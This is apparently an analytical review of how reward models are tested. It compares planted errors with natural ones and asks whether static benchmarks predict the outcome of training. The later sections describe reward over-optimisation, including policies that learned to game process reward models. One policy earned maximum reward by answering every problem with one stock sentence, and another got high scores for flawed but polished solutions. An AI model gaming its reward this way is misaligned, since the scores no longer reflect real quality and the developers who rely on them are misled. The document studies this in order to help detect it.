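| Scorer | Controlled pairs, two pictures | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.0 | 76.9 |
| PickScore | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| HPS v2.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
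| ImageReward | 78.4 | 82.4 |
| Judge | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| SVGFaith-Score | 96.5 | 89.8 |

The judge was more accurate than all three reward models on controlled pairs but less accurate than all three on real outputs, mostly because of ties. It could give only five different scores, and it scored both images the same in 17.9% of the real pairs. It chose the wrong image in only 6.7%. Counting each tie as half correct raises its accuracy on real pairs to 84.3%, about the same as HPS v2.1's.

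Continuous scores can hide the same problem. If two scores that differ by 0.01 or less count as a tie, PickScore's accuracy on the controlled pairs falls from 79.9% to 31.3%, while ImageReward's falls only from 78.4% to 77.9%. PickScore's scores lie in a narrow range, so the same tolerance is much stricter for it. But in MJ-Bench, PickScore held up better than the other scoring models at larger tolerances. The two studies may have scaled PickScore's scores differently, and neither result shows how much useful signal those scores provide after the training algorithm normalises them.

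The labels for the real outputs are slightly biased towards the metrics. After running all the metrics, the team re-examined pairs on which several metrics disagreed with the annotators, but not pairs on which they agreed. It reversed 12 labels and removed 25 pairs.

All the scorers were much less accurate when a strong generator had produced the less faithful picture. Claude Opus 4.6 won 398 of its comparisons and lost 31. When score differences of up to 0.01 count as errors, HPS v2.1 was right in 87.7% of the wins but 32.3% of the losses. ImageReward fell from 90.7% to 54.8%, and SVGFaith-Score from 95.2% to 51.6%. The scorers may be rewarding a polished style even when the content is wrong, since a single score can mix looks with faithfulness. But 31 pairs is a small sample, and the pictures in those pairs may simply be closer in faithfulness. The set also includes pairs in which one generator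 drew both pictures, so they share a style. Higher accuracy on these than on equally close pairs from different generators would point to style as the cause.

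## Do planted errors stand in for the errors models make on their own?

A tester who used only SVGFaith's edited drawings would have chosen the LLM judge over the image reward models, although the judge did worse on real outputs. Tests of text carry the same risk, because a reward model may lower its score for every planted error and still miss the errors a policy makes on its own.

### What a match would require

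Planted errors can replace natural ones in a test only if they are of the same kinds, occur in the same proportions, and are equally hard to detect. They also have to occur together the way natural errors do, since a model that gets one fact about a topic wrong often gets others wrong too.

A mismatch in proportions is the easiest to repair. If a share p_i of the errors is of kind i, and the reward model detects a share d_i of that kind, then

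overall detection rate = Σ p_i d_i

Suppose that a policy's errors are 60% wrong dates and 40% wrong names, and that a reward model detects them at these invented rates:

| Kind of error | Share of errors | Detected when planted | Detected when natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong name | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Overall | 100% | 86% | 46% |

A tester who planted equal numbers of date and name errors would measure 85%, and could correct this to 86% by giving the date errors more weight. But no weighting of 90% and 80% can produce 46%, because a weighted average always lies between the numbers being averaged. The tester can detect the difference in difficulty only by scoring some natural errors.

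Planted and natural errors can also cluster differently, even when they match in every other way. Suppose a policy gets 20% of its claims wrong in answers of five claims each. If the errors fall independently, 33% of the answers have no error, 41% have exactly one, and almost none have five. If the policy is instead accurate on some topics and not others, 80% of the answers could be flawless and 20% entirely wrong. The accidental bracket errors in Fetanat's code study clustered this way, leaving a quarter of the problems with no valid answer. Natural errors can also be consistent with one another. A policy that starts from a wrong date may calculate someone's age from it, so the answer contains no contradiction, whereas an edit that changes only the date creates one.

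### Answers written to be wrong

The most direct comparison for reward models comes from the factuality subset of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues had nine language models answer real users' questions, both as written and with an added instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the team combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones to make each test item. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the team discarded the items on which the two judges disagreed, about 30%.

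Malik and colleagues tried three sources for the inaccurate answers: only natural errors, only errors induced by the instruction, and a mixture. Reward models found the items with only natural errors hardest, and the team concluded that reward models are good at picking up induced errors. The appendix gives no accuracy figures for this comparison, so the size of the gap is unclear. The published subset mixes 213 natural cases with 269 induced ones because natural errors alone gave too few items.

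A model instructed to make a mistake may invent an implausible one. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues prompted language models to add realistic errors to calculations, but the models often announced the mistake or made one that looked unnatural. Two rejected answers in RewardBench 2's cricket example show how much false claims can differ in plausibility. One describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which even a reader who knows nothing about cricket might doubt. The other claims that each Test team plays at least four innings, which looks like a confusion with the usual maximum for both teams together. The appendix doesn't label which of these answers a model wrote under the instruction to make a mistake.

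Items with natural errors and items with planted errors may also differ in their questions, although both kinds of answer came from the same prompts. An item made only of natural errors needs three wrong answers from models that were trying to be right, which happens mostly on hard questions. A reward model built from a similar language model probably also lacks the facts needed to answer those questions. Models instructed to give wrong answers can do so even on questions they know well. The comparison therefore changes the questions along with the errors, and a cleaner version would use natural and planted wrong answers to the same questions.

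Reward models may also have already seen induced errors in training. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two sets of preference data. The best models trained on the Tulu data scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on factuality than the best trained on the Skywork data. The order reversed on the "Focus" subset, where the rejected answers are off-topic because the model that wrote them received an altered question. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base model, the model trained on the Skywork data scored 93.7% on this subset, and the one trained on the Tulu data scored 71.3%. Training data can therefore make one kind of induced failure easy to detect without helping with false claims. But these scores don't separate natural factual errors from induced ones, so they can't be used to tell whether training explains the gap between the two kinds.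 GPT-4o also supplied the preferences in the Tulu data and labelled the factuality items, so part of the Tulu data's advantage may be agreement with GPT-4o.

Finally, the labels for natural errors may be less reliable. When an answer was written under the instruction, we have two reasons to think it is wrong, because the model was told to make an error and GPT-4o judged that it had. For a natural error, we have only GPT-4o's judgement. If a tenth of the labels were reversed in a simple comparison of two answers, a reward model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be right 82% of the time. Claude's check should have removed many wrong labels, but it probably also removed some of the subtlest natural errors, which would have made natural errors look easier to detect than they are.

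Recognising the writer instead of the error does not seem to explain the reward models' choices. Malik and colleagues did find, with answers from eight models, that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. But the team also built items in which a single model wrote all four answers, and these were neither clearly harder nor clearly easier.

The choice of questions is probably an important cause, because the design makes it almost unavoidable. If so, the remedy is to plant errors in answers to questions the policy often gets wrong, instead of questions any model can answer. The comparison also doesn't show how smaller edits would fare. The models wrote the induced answers from scratch, while a graded series like the one about Apollo 11 changes single words in a clean output, which leaves fewer places for traces to appear.

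### Missing and invented arguments

In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024), the planted errors left the text of the answer untouched, so traces of an instruction can't explain the results. The paper studies a chatbot that receives arguments for and against a controversial proposal and has to present all of them and no others. Adding an argument is a hallucination, and leaving one out is a coverage error.

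Annotators found natural errors in the chatbot's answers. To plant an error, the team took a correct answer and changed the list of supplied arguments. Removing an argument that the answer mentions turns the mention into a hallucination, and adding one that it doesn't mention creates a coverage error. In some examples, the team also paraphrased the supplied arguments so a detector couldn't rely on matching words.

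The study compares three detectors. The first measures how many words the answer shares with the supplied arguments. The second, called "salience", uses the internals of the chatbot's own language model to estimate how strongly each word of the answer depends on each supplied word. The third is a classifier built from a language model with 62 billion parameters. Its 503 training examples were all either correct or faulty by construction, so it was not trained on any labelled natural errors.

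The table gives each detector's AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a random faulty example as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Errors in the test | Hallucination: overlap | Hallucination: salience | Hallucination: classifier | Coverage: overlap | Coverage: salience | Coverage: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
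| Natural, a whole argument | 0.840 | 0.808 | 0.953 | 0.795 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| Planted, original wording | 0.772 | 0.736 | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.875 | 0.986 |
| Planted, paraphrased | 0.680 | 0.708 | 0.977 | 0.746 | 0.831 | 0.993 |
| Natural, ambiguous | 0.814 | 0.772 | 0.851 | 0.834 | 0.755 | 0.756 |

The classifier did worse on natural errors than on planted ones. For hallucinations in the original wording, it misordered 0.2% of pairs when the error was planted and 4.7% when it was natural, over twenty times as many. For coverage errors, it misordered 1.4% and 9.5%. Some of the failures on natural errors may be due to wrong labels. A planted error is known to be there because it was inserted, but the team had to judge which natural errors were real. When ten outside annotators checked a sample, their majority verdict agreed with the team's labels on 90% of the hallucinations and 94% of the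 coverage errors.

Natural hallucinations were easier than planted ones for the other detectors, word overlap and salience, which involved no training on errors. The classifier's drop on natural hallucinations may therefore come from its training on planted errors rather than from the natural errors themselves. Difficulty depends on both the error and the detector, so a tester who finds that planted errors are as hard as natural ones for one reward model can't assume the same for the next.

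The choice of test set also affects which detector looks better. Word overlap scores slightly higher than salience on planted coverage errors in the original wording (0.890 vs. 0.875), but salience scores higher on natural ones (0.852 vs. 0.795).

The last row shows the effect of omitting some kinds of error from a test. The chatbot sometimes changed an argument slightly, turning a "consensus" into "unanimity", dropped half of one, repeated one, or presented an argument in favour as one against. The planting method produces none of these errors. The classifier did worse than word overlap on partial coverage and similar errors, though annotators also agreed less about these cases, which may explain part of the drop.

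### Bugs that people put in and bugs that people found

OpenAI ran a similar comparison with computer code and found that the planted errors were harder to catch, at least for people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. They tested it on two sets of Python answers from ChatGPT. In one set, contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The other had natural bugs that a reviewer had already marked down and explained.

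The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to spot. The contractors had access to an LLM critic while inserting bugs, and OpenAI told them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the inserted bugs still became noticeably subtler. A natural bug, by contrast, could enter the test only if a person had already caught it.

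The way natural errors are selected can make them look easier or harder. OpenAI's test included a natural error only if one reviewer could see it. RewardBench 2 included an item made of natural errors only if several capable models failed on the same question. Neither set is a random sample of what models get wrong, so neither supports a general rule about which type of error is harder. A tester who wants a random sample has to draw answers at random and check each one, including those that look fine.

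Contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases with natural bugs and in more than 80% with inserted ones. The human critics also faced different bugs in the two sets, so these figures don't show that the model found inserted bugs more easily. When a bug is easy, both critiques mention it, and contractors have less reason to prefer the model's.

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, to check whether the editing left detectable traces. Small models did poorly, and performance improved steadily with model size. The larger models may have detected such traces, or they may have found the bugs. The same check is worth running on a graded series, with the harmless control versions in place of the unedited code. If a classifier can separate the damaged versions from the controls without seeing the prompt, it is probably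 relying on something other than factual accuracy.

### Covering the errors and still failing

Training a model on planted errors is a stricter test of whether they resemble natural ones. If they do, a model that learns to catch planted errors should also catch natural ones.

Wu and colleagues tried this with small language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on two tasks, four-digit multiplication and Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid. They prepared the data and ran the test as follows:

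1. They trained a version of each model on correct solutions only. For multiplication, they looked through the mistakes of such models, and wrote a program that makes similar ones, such as a forgotten carry or one wrong digit.
2. They planted one to four errors in a fifth of the solutions in a new training set. After each error came a line in which the model admits a mistake, and then the correct step.
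3. They trained a second version of each model on this data. The training rewarded it for producing the admission and the correction but not the error.
4. They showed the second version a partial solution ending in an error and checked whether it admitted the mistake in the next step. The error came either from the program or from the first version of the model.

The planted errors resembled the natural ones closely. For each of 100 faulty multiplications per model, the team drew 10,000 errors from the program at the step where the model had gone wrong. In at least 95% of cases, one of the draws reproduced the model's error exactly. Yet recognition fell sharply when the errors were natural:

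| Model and task | Natural errors that the program reproduced | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 95.3% | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 99.0% | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Not measured | 94% | 8% |

Correction was also worse on natural errors. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. Training on planted errors raised final-answer accuracy by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two of the three models and did not raise it for the third.

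Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, so they added Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. The failure persisted. They conclude that the program matched the errors but not the contexts in which the model tends to make them.

Suppose a model always gets the same 5% of sums wrong and the rest right. A program that plants errors at random steps will put 95% of them in sums the model can do, so the model can detect them by redoing the sum. The model's own errors are all in the other 5%, where redoing the sum gives the same wrong answer. Even if the two sets had the same kinds of errors in the same proportions, the model would detect 95% of the planted errors and none of its own.

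Qwen2.5's behaviour supports this account. After admitting a mistake, it often wrote the same wrong step again, which suggests that this step was still its most likely output. The paper is inconsistent about how often this happened. It reports repeats in 25% of the failed corrections in this setting, but says elsewhere that models almost always repeat an error they admit and don't correct. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural errors and corrected 40%, so more than 60% of its failures were errors it admitted but didn't correct. If it almost always repeated those, the share of repeats should be far above 25%.

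The coverage figures also overstate the match, because an error with only a 0.03% chance of appearing in each draw still has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws. A better measure is the probability that the program gives to the exact error. This exceeded 15% for about 70% of Qwen2.5's faulty solutions but only 30% of gemma-3's. Qwen2.5 also lost less of its ability to recognise errors, as one would expect if a closer match helps. But it is a specialised mathematics model, and two models are too few to confirm this.

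None of these models is a reward model, and a separate reward model need not share the policy's weaknesses. But the natural errors in this experiment came from a sibling model, trained from the same base model on different data, and developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same base model too. Such a reward model could do well on errors planted at random and still miss the ones its policy tends to make. Nobody appears to have tested this by planting errors both at the policy's weak points and at random points in the same answers.

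### Planted errors as a supplement

Other attempts to learn from planted errors have gone better. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward model for reasoning from expert solutions alone. The reward model learns to separate good solutions from bad ones while the policy trains on its scores. In the simplest version, every expert solution counts as good and every policy solution as bad, so the reward model can succeed by recognising the expert's style.

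Their first remedy is to move policy solutions that reach the expert's answer to the good side and leave the rest on the bad side. The second is to add damaged copies of the expert solutions to the bad side. For GSM8K's word problems, a script changes numbers by small amounts, swaps the final answer with an earlier number, or flips the sign of an operation. These copies keep the expert's style, so style no longer identifies a good solution.

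The table shows the effect on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The AUC (in per cent) measures how well the rewards separate right solutions from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. If a model rates solutions as 90% likely to be right but only 60% of them are, the gap is 30 points. The last column shows the gain in accuracy from picking among sampled solutions by reward instead of at random.

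| Training data | AUC | Calibration error | Gain from picking by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 62 | 8 | +4 |
| With answer agreement | 77 | 22 | +8 |
| + changed numbers | 78 | 34 | +10 |
| + swapped numbers | 84 | 27 | +15 |
| + flipped operations | 85 | 31 | +18 |

From the first row to the last, the AUC rises from 62 to 85 and the calibration error from 8 to 31. Answer agreement alone raises the AUC to 77 and the calibration error to 22, so planted errors account for only 8 points of the improvement in AUC and 9 points of the worsening in calibration. Once answer agreement is in place, the policy's own accuracy stays between 56% and 58%.

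The worse calibration doesn't affect how the reward model ranks solutions, which is all the AUC measures. It does matter if a developer rejects every solution below a fixed probability or adds the reward to another score. One possible cause is that each damaged copy adds a bad solution to the training data, so the reward model overestimates how often the policy's solutions are bad. A developer could correct the probabilities afterwards with a small set of labelled natural solutions.

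The bad examples in Fanconi and colleagues' training data included the policy's own wrong solutions, updated as the policy changed, as well as planted errors. This is an important difference from the multiplication experiment, where a program produced every error in the training data. Fanconi and colleagues have weaker evidence that the reward can locate errors within a solution. Its sharpest fall came within seven tokens of the planted error in up to 86.1% of solutions, against 56% by chance, but the test used changed numbers and swapped operators, much like the planted errors in the training data. For natural errors, the paper gives only selected examples.

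Training on planted errors alone can nevertheless work. Trained this way, Chang and colleagues' classifier reached an AUC of 0.953 on natural hallucinations. Adding 70 examples with natural errors to its training data lowered that AUC to 0.920 but raised its AUC on coverage errors from 0.905 to 0.956. CriticGPT was trained mostly on code with inserted bugs, and it still found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated flawless. Critics trained on unmodified code did worse, partly because contractors agreed less about which critique of that code was better.

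The outcomes probably differ because the detectors need different information. Chang and colleagues' classifier can compare the answer with the supplied arguments, so it needs no outside facts. A model checking its own multiplication has to rely on the same ability that produced the error. If this explanation is right, planted errors should be a better guide for reward models that are given a source document than for those that judge factual claims from memory.

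Variety in the planted errors also seems to help. *SynClaimEval* (2025) used artificial claims to train models to check claims against long documents. Training on several types of error gave better results than training only on claims that the document doesn't support, in all but one combination of model and benchmark. Mixing the artificial claims with ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool language models, worked better than either alone.

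### Why plant errors at all

Someone has to find natural errors before they can be used in a test. In Chang and colleagues' study, annotators had to read all of the chatbot's more varied answers, and only a fifth contained an error. The tester then has to trust the annotators. With a planted error, the tester already knows what is wrong and where. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about critiques when they had a description of the bug, and inserted bugs come with such a description.

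However, this knowledge depends on checking. For *FormalRx* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 planted errors in translations of mathematical statements into a formal language that a computer can check. About 14,000 of the roughly 70,000 candidates failed to compile. A second language model then checked the type of error in the rest, which left 52,521, or three-quarters of the total.

Planting errors also lets the tester control severity. A policy rarely writes the same answer with one, two and three errors, so natural errors can't provide a graded series. If the tester instead compares different answers with different numbers of errors, the topic, length and style vary too. The kind of error may also change with severity, as it did in ERRORQUAKE.

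Planting errors may be the only practical way to test for rare failures. Suppose a medical assistant recommends ten times the right dose in one answer out of 10,000. Collecting 100 such answers would take about a million answers and a reliable check of every one. Planting 100 overdoses takes only 100 correct answers about doses. The test can show whether the reward model would penalise the failure, though not how often it happens.

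A tester can make planted errors more like natural ones by using the policy's own mistakes. The tester samples several of the policy's answers to each question, finds a false claim in one of them, and substitutes it for the true claim in a correct answer to the same question. The planted error is then one the policy really makes, on a question that is hard for it, and the rest of the answer is unchanged. This method doesn't reproduce how errors cluster, and it can't supply errors that appear only after a policy has trained on the reward.

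Some natural errors are still needed to check the result. If people label 100 of them from a random sample of answers, a detection rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to rank similar reward models, but easily precise enough to detect a gap like the one between 83% and 20% for gemma-3.

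## Does a good test result predict what happens when a model is trained on the reward?

A test with planted errors scores outputs that someone chose beforehand, while training makes whatever scores well more common. If the policy can write a kind of worthless answer that the reward model scores highly, it will tend to learn to do so during training, whether or not the tester thought of that kind of answer. The reward then keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs stops improving, and often falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

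### Average sensitivity and the worst case

Suppose that 60% of a policy's answers to a question are correct. Another 35% are ordinary wrong answers, which the reward model always scores below the correct ones. The remaining 5% are wrong in a way that the reward model mistakes for excellence, and these score highest of all. In best-of-N sampling, the user gets a correct answer only if the N samples include at least one correct answer and none of the 5%. The probability of this is

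0.95^N − 0.35^N

| Samples (N) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gets a correct answer | 60% | 78% | 80% | 66% | 44% | 19% |

Choosing among a few answers helps, but choosing among many gives far worse results than not choosing at all. Yet this invented reward model picks the correct answer in 87.5% of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. If the tester's planted errors resemble only the ordinary wrong answers, its accuracy is 100%. Average sensitivity depends on how common each kind of error is in the test, but the result of heavy optimisation depends on the highest-scoring kind of error that the policy can reach, even if that kind is rare at first.

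Training can reach much rarer outputs than best-of-N sampling can. Developers usually reduce the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, and a coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If an answer has a probability of one in a million and scores 2 points more than all the others, which are tied, about one in 31,000 sets of 32 samples would include it. With β = 0.1, the theoretical optimum gives it a probability of 99.8%. Real training runs stop short of that optimum, and a policy can't learn from an answer it never samples. But it can approach such an answer gradually, because each small step towards it makes the next one more likely.

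A better reward model helps only up to a point. Tiwari and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that larger reward models delay over-optimisation but don't prevent it.

### High rewards for wrong answers

To observe this with process reward models, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, which was the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model in one run and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the other. The team also tracked how many final answers were right, but did not include this in the reward.

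| Reward model | Reward during training | Highest accuracy or outcome | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7B | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One stock sentence |

The paper's summary gives rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which is a little generous to the Skywork run.

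With the Qwen reward model, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence makes no mathematical claim, so a reward model that looks for the first wrong step has nothing to penalise. A solution's score is its lowest step score, so adding mathematics could not raise the score.

The Skywork run is harder to interpret. The team rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the gain came from style.

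| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The other 57% probably doesn't reflect greater skill at solving the training problems, because accuracy on them stayed close to zero. The 43% is a rough figure because the team rephrased only the trained policy's solutions. If rephrasing also lowers the scores of the untrained policy's solutions, the share due to learned style is smaller.

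The reward model's task was unusually hard in both runs because the policy could solve almost none of these problems. Nearly every solution the policy sampled was wrong, so the reward model had to rank bad solutions against one another. The experiment shows that the reward can rise without any gain in ability, but not that the same rewards would ruin a policy that already solved half of its problems.

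### What the edited solutions had revealed

Qwen seemed better at detecting errors in the earlier tests with edited solutions. Its scores fell much further than Skywork's when a solution contained a false assumption or no longer matched the numbers in the question. A developer who chose the reward model with the higher average sensitivity would have chosen Qwen and ended up with a policy that wrote one sentence. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier tests used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model and the training run used the smaller one.

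One static result did point towards the failure. Removing the question lowered Qwen's score by only 0.07 on average, which suggests that the score depends little on whether a solution addresses the question, and the stock sentence would suit any question. But this is easier to see in hindsight, since ordinary solutions restate much of the problem.

None of the eight edits emptied a solution of its content, so none came close to the output that the model learned to produce in training. A graded series could easily have included such an output by deleting more and more steps until only the opening line remained. If the reward model had scored that last version as highly as the full solution, the tester would have known about the flaw before training.

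The static tests were falsely reassuring about style. Rephrasing had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, while it lowered the smaller model's scores for the trained policy's solutions by 0.169. The smaller model may be more sensitive to wording, but training could produce such a gap even with the same reward model. An invariance test measures the effect of a typical change in wording, whereas training steers the policy toward the particular wordings that raise the score most, and rephrasing removes all of them at once.

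A more aggressive test didn't settle the matter either. When Tiwari and colleagues searched for text that would inflate the scores, they exposed the small Skywork model's weakness but not Qwen's.

### Measuring lost confidence

A fixed test might still predict training results if it measured something more informative than whether the preferred answer wins. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure how much confidence a reward model loses when someone edits the text. They use ten kinds of edit. Five change the prompt, for example with typos or an irrelevant web link, and five change the answers, for example with synonyms, Markdown or a translation. Most of these should leave the meaning intact, so the method is closer to an invariance test than to a graded degradation test. For each kind of edit, it works as follows:

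1. For every pair of a preferred and a rejected answer, convert the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. This is the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer.
2. Edit the text and calculate the confidence again.
3. Subtract the new confidence from the old one, so that a positive difference is a loss.
4. Divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get the effect size. Multiply this by the square root of the number of pairs to get the test statistic, t.
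5. Give each difference a random sign, plus or minus, and recalculate t. Repeat this B times. If the edit has no systematic effect, these values should look much like the real one.
6. Count the c repeats in which t is at least as large as the real value. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).
7. Adjust the significance threshold to allow for testing ten kinds of edit. The reward model fails if the p-value is below the threshold and the effect size is above a limit that the tester chooses.

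Here is an invented example with six pairs:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the edit | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Confidence after the edit | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Every confidence stays above 0.5, so accuracy is 100% before and after the edit. But the mean loss is 0.117 and the standard deviation is 0.061, so the effect size is 1.9. Of the 64 possible combinations of signs, only the one in which all six are losses gives a t-statistic this large, so the p-value is about 0.016.

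The test uses every pair but reduces them to the mean and spread of the differences, although the paper describes this as a comparison of whole distributions of confidence. It is better at detecting consistent losses than at measuring large ones. If every loss in the example were a tenth as large, the effect size and the p-value would be the same.

### Ten reward models

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models, then trained policies with five that the audit rated low-risk and five that it rated high-risk. With each reward model, they trained two policies from the same version of Llama 3 8B, the first on clean prompts and the second on prompts edited with instructions that steered its answers towards the styles used in the audit. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers on 100 prompts, under instructions to judge content and ignore style. A low win rate for the second policy means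 that the edits did more damage in training.

The table shows how well two measures from the audit predicted this win rate. The intervals are approximate, calculated from each correlation and the sample size of ten.

| Measure | Spearman correlation with win rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size of the loss in confidence | −0.881 | −0.97 to −0.55 |
| Change in accuracy | −0.261 (p = 0.47) | −0.77 to 0.46 |

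When a reward model lost more confidence under the edits, the policy trained on it also suffered more from them. The change in accuracy was not significantly correlated with the win rate. If a rise in accuracy counts as positive, as the paper's wording suggests, the correlation also has the opposite sign from the one expected.

But with only ten reward models, the second interval is so wide that accuracy could still be a useful predictor. The selection also favours the first measure, because the team chose reward models from the two ends of the risk scale, which tends to inflate a correlation with risk. It didn't choose them for large or small changes in accuracy. A fairer comparison would draw reward models at random, or choose some for each measure.

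The result also doesn't show that the audit predicts how good a policy will be. The win rate compares two policies trained with the same reward model, so a reward model that trained two equally poor policies would look robust. And the audit used the same kinds of edits that appeared in the policies' training, whereas developers usually don't know in advance what their policy will learn to write.

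Even so, in Wu's experiment with swapped preference labels, the reward margin shrank before accuracy fell, which fits the idea that confidence can weaken before any ranking changes. This is a reason to report the size of each drop in reward across a graded series, as well as the order of the outputs.

### Benchmark scores and later performance

The most direct way to check a benchmark is to train policies with several reward models and see whether the benchmark predicted which policies would be best. Few studies do this because it is expensive. Frick and colleagues did in 2024, and had the public judge the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Among the best reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

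That finding concerns only models near the top of the ranking, where differences in score may reflect quirks of the benchmark more than real differences in quality. It doesn't mean that a bad reward model would have been a better choice. The finding still matters, because a developer would be choosing between those top models.

To get closer to training conditions, Frick and colleagues built a benchmark from natural answers. A language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and an automatic check marked each one right or wrong. The reward model then picked its favourite from K of the answers, with K rising from 1 to 32. If g(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the curve they plot is

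score(K) = average of g(the answer with the highest reward among K)

They record the curve's highest value and its value at K = 32. If the curve peaks early and then falls, as in the invented example with the 5% of misleading answers, the difference between the two values measures the over-optimisation. Many reward models showed this pattern on MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems.

Pairwise accuracy on the same benchmark, in per cent, suggests one reason:

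| Reward model | Mathematics (MATH) | Code (MBPP-Plus) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79 | 68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68 | 74 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65 | 49 |
| internLM2-7B-Reward | 73 | 44 |
| Baseline based on verbosity | 50 | 31 |

A test result for one kind of task is weak evidence about another, because the effect of a bias depends on what the policy writes. A preference for verbose answers neither helps nor hurts on average in mathematics, but in code it leads to the wrong program being chosen more than two-thirds of the time. A reward model with this preference could do well in a test on mathematics and then choose steadily worse programs as the number of samples grows.

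According to Frick and colleagues, picking the best of 32 answers shifts a model's outputs about as far from the original as ordinary reinforcement learning does. If so, a curve of this kind can preview the effects of training with little compute. But it can't predict a collapse like the one with the Qwen reward model, because a policy that tries to solve the problem would almost never produce a single empty sentence as one of its 32 answers.

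Malik and colleagues made a similar comparison for RewardBench 2 in 2025. Scores on the benchmark were strongly correlated with results in best-of-N sampling, but they predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. A reward model with a good score could still train a poor policy when the two were built from different base models. The team therefore advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the finished reward model directly.

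Following this advice carries a risk, because a reward model with the same base model as the policy may miss the errors that the policy tends to make. But Malik and colleagues' results suggest that a mismatch can also cause problems, perhaps because the reward model is then scoring unfamiliar kinds of text. Their benchmark scores each reward model on answers from many language models, so it can't measure how well the reward model will score one particular policy's answers.

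### Correlations across tasks and within them

Even when a study has measured both reward and true quality, the correlation between them can be misleading if it mixes different tasks. In this invented example, a policy makes three attempts at an easy task and three at a hard one:

| Attempt | Easy task: reward | Easy task: quality | Hard task: reward | Hard task: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
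| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The Pearson correlation between reward and quality is 0.98 over all six attempts, but −1 within each task, because the reward rises as quality falls. The overall correlation is high only because the reward separates easy tasks from hard ones. An algorithm such as GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would push the policy towards the worst attempt in each column.

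Pooling results across tasks can also hide a relationship that exists within them. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that build prediction models from tables of data, for example to predict which customers will leave a bank. The reward comes from a formula, not a learned model. The formula weights measured performance at 0.55, checks on the code at 0.30 and planning at 0.15, then subtracts penalties for bad practice. When the team pooled all runs across eight language models and ten tasks, the correlation between an agent's final reward and its quality on hidden test data was slightly negative. Within tasks, the correlation averaged 0.296 (confidence interval 0.160 to 0.434) and was positive for nine of the ten.

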